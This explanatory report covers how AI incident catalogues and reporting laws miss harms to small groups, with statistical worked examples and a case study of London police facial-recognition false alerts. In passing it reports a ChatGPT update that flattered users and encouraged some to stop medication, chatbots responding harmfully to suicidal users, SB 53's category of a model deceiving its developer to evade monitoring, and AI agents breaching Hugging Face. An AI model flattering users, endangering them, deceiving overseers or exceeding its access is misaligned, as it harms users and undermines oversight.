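# Detecting AI harms in small populations where incident reports are sparse

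## How harms to small groups drop out of the record

AI incident monitoring means collecting records of harm from AI systems in everyday use and looking for patterns in them. The idea comes from older fields. Aviation authorities have kept accident files for decades, and drug regulators gather reports of side effects that clinical trials were too small to find. Governments, researchers and volunteers now try to do something similar for the AI systems that screen job applicants, transcribe medical appointments or drive taxis.

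Monitoring based on incident reports works best for harms that are common or spectacular. It works badly for a small population, meaning a group with so few members, or so few exposed to a system, that even a serious harm produces only a handful of cases. Speakers of a minority language and people with a rare disability are often small populations in this sense. If a system fails one in fifty of 300 such users, it harms six people, and perhaps one of them complains. An analyst then has to decide whether that single complaint reflects more than bad luck or, if nobody complains, whether anyone was harmed.

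### Two kinds of database

Most of the public record of AI harm is in incident catalogues, databases of notable harms that editors or software compile mostly from news reports. One of these, the AI Incident Database, relies on people sending in articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 1,460 incidents in the database in May 2026. By late September, the newest entry on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1,697, though entry numbers are not an exact count. At the time of the May count, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions, and most of them submit incidents they happen to read about.

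The other large catalogue belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software takes AI-related stories from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in May. The total overstates recorded harm because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. Hazards made up more than a third of the May total. Entries dated 5 December include a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. Duplicates also inflate the total. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got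 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed repeats and general trend stories. Even so, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the entries probably cover only a subset of the world's incidents.

An individual reporting system, unlike an incident catalogue, is a database in which people report their own experiences with a specific system. The model is the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which takes reports about particular vaccines from the people who received them. Because the reports concern one product, an analyst can ask how many people used it and divide the number of reports by that figure, which isn't possible with a catalogue that covers every AI system in the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025, revised June 2026)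 that they knew of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

Social media makes up for missing incident reports on some failures. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. So many users complained online that the company withdrew the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects only a small group of users has neither of these features to draw attention to it.

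The law does not supply the missing reports either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to authorities but does not require anyone to pool or publish them. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and the most extreme events.

### Small, silent or missing

A group may be missing from a database for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the group is too small to study.

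Some groups are so small that even if every harmed member filed a report, there would be very few reports. Longer observation helps, and so do statistical methods that combine the group's data with information from other groups.

Members of a small group may also under-report harms because they don't know where to complain, don't trust whoever is asking, or read the language of the form poorly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) note in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, drawing on earlier research, that reporting rates differ between subgroups. Waiting longer does little to correct under-reporting, since people who do not report this year will probably not report next year either. The analyst needs outside evidence of how many harmed people do not report.

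The group can also be missing from the data even when its members have complained. Their reports may never reach the database, or may arrive with nothing to identify the group. The OECD monitor lets users filter incidents by affected stakeholder, and the options include children, women, workers and trade unions, but not disability, ethnicity or Indigenous peoples. A keyword search may still find some of those cases. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) had to devise their own categories of harmed people and label 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database by hand. One of their eight categories, "vulnerable individual", covers everyone harmed because of a protected characteristic, so readers cannot use the labels to separate deaf people from elderly people.

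A simple product keeps the three problems apart:

**expected recorded reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate × capture rate**

Exposure is the number of people, decisions or uses in which the harm could have occurred. The harm rate is the share of those in which it did occur. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people who file a report, and the capture rate is the share of filed reports that reach the database under analysis. Smallness lowers the exposure, under-reporting lowers the reporting rate, and a capture rate of zero removes a group from the data however many reports its members file. A database with no field for the group has the same effect on any count by group. (The formula leaves out mistaken reports from people whom the system did not harm, which push the count up.)

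Suppose a benefits agency interviews claimants by telephone and uses an AI system to transcribe the calls. The system sometimes garbles an answer, and the agency then refuses a claim it should have granted. In one year, the agency interviews 4,000 claimants who stammer. If 1% of them lose a benefit this way, 40 people are harmed. If one in ten of those people reports it, there are four reports, and if a quarter of reports reach the incident database, the expected count there is one.

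| Situation | Exposure | Harm rate | Reporting rate | Capture rate | Expected recorded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other claimants | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 250 |
| Claimants who stammer | 4,000 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 1 |
| The group is ten times smaller | 400 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 0.1 |
| The system is ten times safer | 4,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 25% | 0.1 |
| Harmed people rarely report | 4,000 | 1% | 1% | 25% | 0.1 |
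| Reports rarely reach the database | 4,000 | 1% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1 |

Even when one report is expected, the record will be empty more than a third of the time. When 0.1 reports are expected, the record will usually be empty. That could be good news, because the system is safer, or it could reflect any of the other three cases. Suppose instead that the system harmed stammering claimants at five times the ordinary rate. The database would then hold about five reports from them and 250 from everyone else, so ranking groups by number of reports would put stammering claimants at the bottom.

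The same confusion arises with real data. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users came to them for support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using OpenAI's published usage figures and percentages, they estimated about 2.4 million such responses in 2024, out of 4 million relevant conversations, and 4 million in 2025, out of 12 million. Entries rose sixfold and harmful responses rose by a factor of 1.7, while the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough. They apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the paper places them in the second of its four tiers of evidence. It gives a probability of only 59% to its conclusion that use grew while the risk per conversation fell. The estimates also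 treat users of all ages alike, although most of the publicised suicides involve teenagers, so the risk to a smaller group could have risen while the average risk fell.

### The path into a catalogue

The reporting rate and the capture rate each combine several steps. Mengesha and colleagues separate these steps into a funnel of six stages, and an incident can drop out at any of them.

*Detection* requires the harm to take a form that somebody can notice. A claimant who receives a refusal letter may never see the transcript behind it. *Attribution* means recognising the harm as an AI failure, and the claimant may well blame a careless clerk or herself. *Recording* requires someone to create a record and the record to survive, which it will not if the agency deletes its call audio after a month and keeps no other trace. *Disclosure* brings the record to a person who reports it, and a confidential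 appeal file never reaches such a person. *Capture* happens when the database picks up the report. If the report is a story in a local weekly, one of the regular contributors or the OECD's news service has to notice it.

The sixth stage is *scope*, where a report must fit the database's definition of an incident. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two catalogues, both of which define an incident as a single event. Harms that build up slowly without a triggering event, such as a year of slightly worse transcripts for people who stammer, are unlikely to appear in either catalogue.

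Each stage acts only on the incidents that passed the one before, so the pass rates multiply. If 80% of incidents get through each of the six stages, about 26% reach the catalogue, compared with about 1.6% if 50% get through each. A moderate disadvantage at every stage can therefore leave one group's incidents with about 6% of the visibility of another's.

Mengesha and colleagues also grade kinds of harm by how likely they are to be included. The most likely are sudden, dramatic, novel harms that are unmistakably the work of AI and that affect articulate, well-resourced, English-speaking individuals in regulated sectors. Examples include a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot answer that spreads online. Bias cases that people pursue through the courts and incidents that surface in academic surveys have a moderate chance. Slow, diffuse harms to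 marginalised or remote populations have a low chance, especially in unregulated fields where those involved have reasons to keep quiet. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

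This grading is based on judgement about how news and litigation work, not on measured pass rates for each stage. It is plausible, and the catalogues' history gives it some support, at least for capture. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how the AI Incident Database came to hold a cluster of entries from Kosovo. Reports of manipulated media around an election led Atherton, who compiles the roundup, to search the local coverage and work backwards. The search found incidents that had received little or no attention abroad, and at least a dozen of the 148 entry numbers added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Because the search changed the capture rate and not the rate of harm, Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Delay in adding incidents has a similar effect. The database added an entry in September 2026 on the arrest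 of a Kansas police officer for tracking his wife with a licence-plate reader, which a local television station had reported in October 2022.

The share of incidents that enters the record also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of attention while others decline or fluctuate. A falling incident count for a small group may mean only that journalists have moved on to another subject.

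### Four statistical terms

Suppose an auditor stops relying on incident reports and rechecks 200 claims from people who stammer. Among all claimants, 1% lose a benefit because of a garbled transcript, so she should expect about two cases if stammering makes no difference, but she finds five.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, the chance of five or more cases when two are expected is 5.3%. The probability that the system treats the group fairly is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely unfair treatment was before the audit began.

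A *false alarm* occurs when a test flags a harm that does not exist. The auditor controls this risk by fixing a threshold in advance. If she raises the alarm at five or more cases, the probability of a false alarm is 5.3%, slightly over the customary limit of 5%. A threshold of six lowers it to 1.7%. With counts this low, no threshold gives a probability in between. Checking again after every new report adds another chance of a false alarm each time. Dai and colleagues, who study how to test reports as they arrive, therefore require the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to stay below the chosen limit.

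*Power* is the probability that a test detects a harm of a stated size if that harm exists. If the system harms stammering claimants at twice the ordinary rate, the auditor should expect four cases, and she has only a 21% chance of reaching her threshold of six and detecting the harm. If she could recheck 2,000 claims instead, a threshold of 29 cases would keep the chance of a false alarm under 5% and give her a 97% chance of detecting the doubled rate.

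A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true rate that are compatible with the data. A method that produces 95% intervals will include the true rate in at least 95% of many repeated samples. Five cases in 200 is a rate of 2.5%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 5.8%. Fifty cases in 2,000 is the same rate, but with a narrower interval, from about 1.9% to 3.3%, which is entirely above the ordinary 1%. The smaller audit's interval includes both 1% and 5%, so the audit cannot rule out either that stammering makes no difference or that it raises the risk fivefold.

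## Defining the group, the harm and who was exposed

An analyst who starts from incident reports has to decide who belongs to the affected group, which failures to count, and how many people in the group the system dealt with. An auditor who rechecks 200 claims knows the equivalent facts from the start, but a complaint that a transcription system can't cope with "people like me" leaves all three open. The same ten reports can support opposite conclusions depending on what the analyst decides, as happened with police facial recognition in London in 2025.

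### A question with a number for an answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a four-part form called SORT, modelled on one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. The *subject* is whoever or whatever is at risk. The *opportunity* is what exposes them to the harm, the *risk event* is the harm to be counted, and the *timeframe* is the period of observation. The benefits agency might ask, "Among claimants who stammer and whose interviews the system transcribed, how many lost a benefit in a calendar year because of a garbled transcript?"

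Each part of the question excludes some cases. For example, it leaves out a claimant who got her money even though the system garbled her answers. The analyst could include her by counting garbled answers instead of lost benefits. If one garbled interview in ten leads to a refusal, the agency's 40 refusals imply 400 garbled interviews, and 400 cases are far easier to study than 40. The drawback is that many of the 400 harmed nobody. For a small population this is often worth accepting, because a serious harm may be too rare to count even when the fault behind it is common.

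In the study of chatbots and self-harm, the subject is a conversation rather than a person, so someone who has twenty conversations counts twenty times. The opportunity is a user's request for support, the risk event is a harmful response, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

Nobody publishes the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it. They took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who are American and scaled up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic, which gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI says around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applying that rate produced the yearly totals of 4 million and 12 million conversations. For the harm, they used OpenAI's published comparisons of its models to estimate that 60% of responses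 were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Exposure rose about threefold while harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold, so harm per exposure fell. The paper labels this trend "mitigating". The other labels are "escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "concentrating" when exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" when both fall. A simulation that allowed for error in the estimates put the chance of "escalating" at 10% and could not classify the trend in 32% of runs.

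The label "concentrating" is particularly important for monitoring small populations. It would fit a vendor that moves most customers to a better product and leaves a few on the old one. But an analyst can apply it only after looking at those few separately, because a pooled figure can hide them completely. Suppose teenagers had 5% of the self-harm conversations in both years, and the harmful share of their conversations rose from 60% to 80%. Their harmful conversations would have quadrupled, from 120,000 to 480,000. If everyone else's harmful share fell to 31%, the national totals would exactly match Mengesha and colleagues' estimates, and the label would still be "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately. Character.AI, the largest companion app, went from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

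The paper recommends comparing the incidents that match every slot in a question with those that match only some, and says that a question with many partial matches and few full ones may be too narrow. This advice is risky for small groups. A question about teenage suicides would probably have few full matches and many partial matches involving adults. Broadening "teenagers" to "users" would give the analyst more data, but the question would no longer be about teenagers. It is safer to keep the narrow question and report both counts.

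Exposure needs to be defined with the same care. To classify the trend in voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues had to use a whole population as the denominator instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, and they call the result rather weak. The agency could make the same mistake. If 4,000 of its claimants stammer but the system transcribed interviews with only 1,000 of them, dividing by 4,000 would understate the harm rate by a factor of four.

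### Drawing the line around a group

When a category has very few members, the usual response is to merge it with another category or put it in "other". Holistic AI, a company that sells audits of AI systems, discusses merging the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and Native American or Alaska Native categories in hiring data. It warns that the merged group may still be too small, and that merging makes bias against either group harder to find.

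Combining a small group with a larger one can hide harm to the small group. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of a group of 300 people and 1% of a group of 2,700. The combined rate is 57 in 3,000, or 1.9%, which looks only slightly worse than the larger group's 1%. If the system had favoured one group and penalised the other, the two effects might cancel out in the combined rate.

Merging small groups makes sense when the same fault would affect everyone in the combined group. A transcription system trained on fluent speech might miss words both from people who stammer and from people whose speech is slurred after a stroke, so an auditor could count them together. Adding wheelchair users because they are also disabled would only dilute the result. Statistical methods can also use data from other groups while keeping a separate estimate for each.

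Harm can also fall on people with a particular combination of traits. A system might work for men who stammer and for fluent women but fail women who stammer, if nearly all the recordings of stammering in its training data came from men. Stammering is several times more common in men, so perhaps 800 of the agency's 4,000 stammering claimants are women. If one in fifty of those women takes the interview in Welsh, that leaves 16, and at a harm rate of 1% the system would harm one of them about every six years. No analyst can check every combination, and checking a hundred would produce up to five false alarms at the customary 5% limit. It's better to name a few combinations in advance, each with a reason to expect harm.

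Someone then has to decide who belongs to the group. People can identify themselves, an official can judge by appearance, or software can infer membership from a name or postcode, and the three methods produce different groups. Self-identification is normally the most respectful method and often the most accurate, but it depends on people being willing to answer. Suppose only 1,000 of the 4,000 claimants who stammer have told the agency. If a stammering association collects all 40 cases of lost benefits and divides by the agency's 1,000, it gets a harm rate of 4% when the true rate is 1%. The count of cases and the count of people exposed therefore have to use the same definition of the group. For some systems, identity may not be the relevant trait. The skin tone a camera records, for example, may matter more than the ethnicity the person would write on a form.

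Members of the group may also claim a say in these decisions. *Indigenous data sovereignty* is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These go further than privacy law, which mostly protects individuals. A table without names can still harm a nation of 600 people, for instance if a bank interprets a high rate of failed identity checks as a high rate of fraud.

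Authority to control would let the community decide which failures to count, whether to publish the results, and whether an analyst may group them under "other". The community can also refuse to take part, in which case the analyst has no estimate and should record the refusal as the reason. The principles are harder to apply to people who stammer, because they have no government and their associations can't consent for everyone. A reporting scheme run by the community itself is one practical substitute.

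### Rules that leave small groups out

Some small groups are missing from published results because a rule permits or requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. For each sex and each racial or ethnic category, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. According to Holistic AI, writing before enforcement began in July 2023, the adopted rules let auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the sample. The published summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for that category.

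The reason for the exclusion is statistical, as ratios based on a handful of applicants are unstable. Holistic AI cites advice that a group should make up at least 5–10% of the sample for the analysis to mean much. But a percentage is a poor guide to how much data there is. In a pool of 200 applicants, a group of five is above the 2% threshold, although one extra hire changes its selection rate by 20 percentage points. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor may exclude a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to show that a selection rate of 15%, against 20% for the leading group, is not just chance. A minimum number of applicants would be a better threshold. Anyone with the summary can still calculate an excluded group's ratio by dividing its selection rate by the leading group's.

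Official statistics follow stricter rules for a different reason, which is to protect privacy. Many agencies refuse to publish table cells below a minimum count. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not let researchers publish counts of one to ten patients. If a table shows that two stammering claimants in a small town lost their benefits, neighbours may recognise both. If it shows that all three of the town's stammering claimants lost their benefits, anyone who knows one of them learns that she lost hers.

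Readers can sometimes work out a hidden small cell from the rest of the table. If a table gives 52 refusals in the town and 50 among other claimants, subtraction shows that the hidden group had two. Statisticians therefore hide a second cell, which may mean withholding the figure for a group that was large enough to publish.

Analysts sometimes treat hidden cells as zeros, which is a bad mistake. The Medicare rule allows true zeros to appear, so a hidden count normally means between one and ten cases. In a group of 300, that is a rate between 0.3% and 3.3%. (The exception is a cell hidden only to protect its neighbour, which could hold more.)

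AI developers apply similar minimums to their own usage data, which is often the only good record of exposure. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a language model to summarise users' conversations without identifying details and group the summaries by topic. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts, so that staff don't read about one recognisable person. This protects users, especially those who discuss their health or immigration status with a chatbot, but it can also hide small groups. If sixty people use a chatbot to draft asylum statements in a rare language and the minimum is a hundred accounts, the published analysis will omit both their problems and the fact that they used the chatbot.

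A publisher can soften these rules by releasing a range, letting vetted researchers use the full data in a secure setting, or combining years until the count passes the minimum. Combining years is the easiest, but AI systems change quickly, so a three-year total may mix a version that worked badly for the group with one that did not.

### Sensitive data and bias checks in the EU

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups, or between disabled and other users, requires data on each user's ethnicity or disability. EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. The AI Act originally added an exception for checking for bias in high-risk systems, which include many tools used in hiring and public benefits.

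An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has widened that exception. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. A new Article 4a exceptionally lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this permission also applies to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

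Under the safeguards, the organisation may use the data only if it cannot reach the same goal with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. It must limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. According to National Law Review's summary, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026, when the amendment was still a proposal, that the processing stay strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns in its briefing on the amendment that biased AI can cause disabled people real harm, but finding that bias requires sensitive data, including facts about their health.

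The necessity test may be easier to meet for a small group than for a large one. Synthetic data imitates patterns in existing records, and a small group may have too few. Anonymisation also tends to fail, because removing the name from the file of the only deaf Kurdish speaker in a district does little to hide who she is. Being so easy to identify also makes a leak more dangerous for her. Under the deletion rule, an auditor who wants to know a year later whether a correction worked has to collect the data again.

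Article 4a lets a European employer check carefully how its hiring tool treats a small minority, but the Act's obligations on high-risk systems do not yet require it to do so. Those obligations, which cover systems of the kind listed in Annex III and include examining data for bias, will apply from 2 December 2027 rather than August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Ten false alerts in London

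London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition to scan people's faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. If the software finds a close enough match, it alerts an officer, who reviews the match and decides whether to stop the person. An alert is false if the passer-by is not the person on the watchlist.

The Metropolitan Police published an annual report on 31 October 2025. The accompanying announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), put the number of false alerts at ten, from more than three million faces scanned, but did not mention ethnicity. According to the report, as quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people were Black, but this was "based on a very small sample size" and any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother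 Watch, a civil liberties group, called the 80% figure disturbing.

The number of people harmed depends on which event counts as the harm. Officers spoke to six of the ten people who were falsely flagged, each for under five minutes, and arrested none. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports a much larger group. In calendar 2025, the cameras led police to stop 925 people against whom they took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology. Many of the 925 were probably on the watchlist for good reason, for example because officers wanted to check that they were obeying a court order. The number of people harmed in roughly a year is therefore zero if only wrongful arrests count, six if wrongful stops count, ten if every false alert counts,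 and up to 925 if every stop that led to no further action counts.

The timeframe also matters, because the report covers 11 September 2024 to 10 September 2025 and so leaves out the best-known case. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

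Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on the reference share, the fraction of all exposed people who belong to the group. If a share *p* of the people scanned were Black and the system treated everyone alike, the binomial distribution gives the chance that at least eight of ten independent false alerts would involve Black people:

**45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰**

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten. At a reference share of 40% they come to 0.0106, 0.0016 and 0.0001, or 0.012 in total.

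| Assumed Black share of people scanned | Basis | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | London's residents at the 2021 census | 0.000004 |
| 27% | Rough estimate from where the police put the cameras | 0.0007 |
| 40% | Residents of Thornton Heath, one heavily scanned area | 0.012 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 0.055 |

The result is significant at the 5% level only if the reference share is below about 49%. So the force's statement is correct if roughly half or more of the people scanned were Black, and wrong under this test if the share was much lower.

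Neither the announcement nor the BBC's account of the report gives the reference share. This may be partly because of a privacy safeguard. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case about the cameras, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match, which leaves no record for working out the ethnic mix of three million faces.

The next best evidence is the cameras' locations. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place in…* (2025) counts 92 of 180 deployments in 2024 in areas with an above-average share of Black residents, using approximate locations. It names three such areas, where the share was 34%, 36% and 40.1%. If all 92 deployments had been in areas with a 40% share and the rest in areas at the London average, the average share across all deployments would be about 27%. On that basis,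 the imbalance is well beyond what chance would explain.

However, the people who pass the cameras are not the same population as residents. Westminster has had more deployments than any other borough, and its streets are full of commuters and tourists. In August 2025 the force also used the cameras on routes to the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture, where the crowds may have been much more heavily Black than any London borough. It would still take many such crowds to bring the year's average to 49%. The ethnicity data for the ten people are also weaker than the census figures, which come from people's own answers. Officers never stopped four of the ten, so nobody can have asked them how they identify.

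The expected share of false alerts involving Black people also depends on the watchlist, because each false alert matches a passer-by to someone on it. Suppose the software confuses people only with others of the same ethnicity and is equally accurate for everyone. If 40% of passers-by and 60% of the watchlist are Black, 24% of all possible pairs are of two Black people. Another 24% are of two people who aren't Black, counting everyone else as one group. Half of all false alerts would then involve Black people even though the software has no bias. Compared with that half, eight out of ten false alerts involving Black people would fall just short of statistical significance.

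South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the police attribute ethnic imbalances in alerts to deployments in crime hotspots, which they say often overlap with deprived communities. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch blames a watchlist that disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. Either explanation could hold without faulty software, and the harm to a person whom police wrongly stop is the same in both cases. To judge whether the operation as a whole burdens Black Londoners more than others, the natural comparison is with their 13.5% share of the city's population, and on that comparison chance is not a serious explanation. Judging whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces requires the missing figures for the crowd and the watchlist.

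In any case, a non-significant result would have been weak evidence that the software did not wrongly flag Black faces more often than others. With ten alerts and a reference share of 40%, the result would be significant only if at least eight of the ten people flagged were Black. Even if the system wrongly flagged Black faces at twice the rate of others, the chance of that would be about 13%.

The police also rely on controlled testing. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites the National Physical Laboratory's finding that the system is accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. The threshold is the similarity score above which the software raises an alert, typically 0.64. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, the laboratory found significantly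 more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56, but no significant imbalance at 0.60 or above. Pete Fussey, a University of Essex sociologist who has studied the force's cameras since their trials, objects that this conclusion rests on seven false matches. If so, the police are ruling out bias on the basis of fewer cases than the ten false alerts they dismiss as too few to show it.

The laboratory has found very large gaps between ethnic groups in the false positive rates of a different police system, which searches the Police National Database. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, gives the rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. We can't assume the live cameras have the same gaps, but this result makes it harder to dismiss in advance a real difference in their accuracy.

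Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court over its camera policy and lost in April 2026. The ruling did not settle the statistical argument, because their case was about whether the policy gave officers too much discretion. The High Court noted that they had not developed their concerns about ethnic minorities into a separate challenge, and on the evidence before them, the judges were not persuaded that discrimination affected the policy's lawfulness. Observers could estimate the missing reference share by tallying passers-by at a random sample of deployments, without keeping any images.

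## Setting up reporting with the affected community

The ten false alerts in London became public because the police count their alerts. For most harms to small groups, nobody keeps such a count, so outsiders learn of them only if somebody reports them.

### Who must report, and who may

CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, which summarises a 2024 proposal from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides incident reporting into mandatory, voluntary and citizen channels. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report specified incidents. Voluntary reporting permits and encourages people to report, often with guidelines. Citizen reporting is similar but takes reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

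CSET considers mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each inadequate alone, and for small populations they fail in different ways. A company with a legal duty to report has the logs and can't withhold an incident to avoid embarrassment, but it reports only the incidents it knows about that meet the legal definition. Benefits clerks who report voluntarily handle hundreds of cases, so they may notice a pattern that no single claimant could. In healthcare, however, CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Citizen reports can describe harms that no law lists, provided the harmed person recognises the harm and reports it.

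Legislators have concentrated on mandatory reporting, which as of December 2026 does little for small groups. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects several member states. A single death or case of serious harm to health is enough to require a report. Breaches of fundamental-rights law, including discrimination, also count, and most harms in hiring, credit and benefits would fall into this category.

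For rights breaches, though, the number of people affected matters. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission wants to spare authorities many reports that call for no action. The draft does not define "large scale", but one of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. A system that excluded an entire small group might therefore qualify. The 40 claimants who stammer and lose a benefit are a harder case, because they make up only 1% of their group and about 0.004% of all claimants. A provider could plausibly conclude that it has nothing to report.

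Providers also probably don't have to report yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, a timeline of the legal changes, lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* defers the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it seems to cover little until then. Article 85 does let any person or organisation complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act. A stammering association could use it, but would have to allege a breach and not just a harm.

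California's SB 53 covers different companies and different events. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines four kinds of incident:

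- harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour
- death or injury after loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

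The number of victims is therefore only part of the obstacle. If a transcription error caused every stammering claimant in California to lose a benefit, it would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident, and it would not become one if it affected a million people. Members of the public may send reports, but the reporting form has to include the reasons the incident qualifies. The office must review developers' reports, whereas it "may review reports submitted by members of the public".

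New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, but the act does not require any reports until it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and has the same optional review of public reports, but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The two states also define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

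| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Discrimination against a small group | Only if "on a large scale", under the draft guidance | Not covered | Not covered |
| Route for the public | Complaint about a breach of the Act | Report that the state may review | Report that the state may review |
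| Position in December 2026 | Duty in force, high-risk classification deferred | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Even dramatic events can fall below California's reporting threshold. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but state officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the policy research group GovAI. GovAI recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses. If legislators did the same for ordinary systems, small groups would benefit, because the benefits agency has far more near misses, such as garbled interviews, than wrongful refusals.

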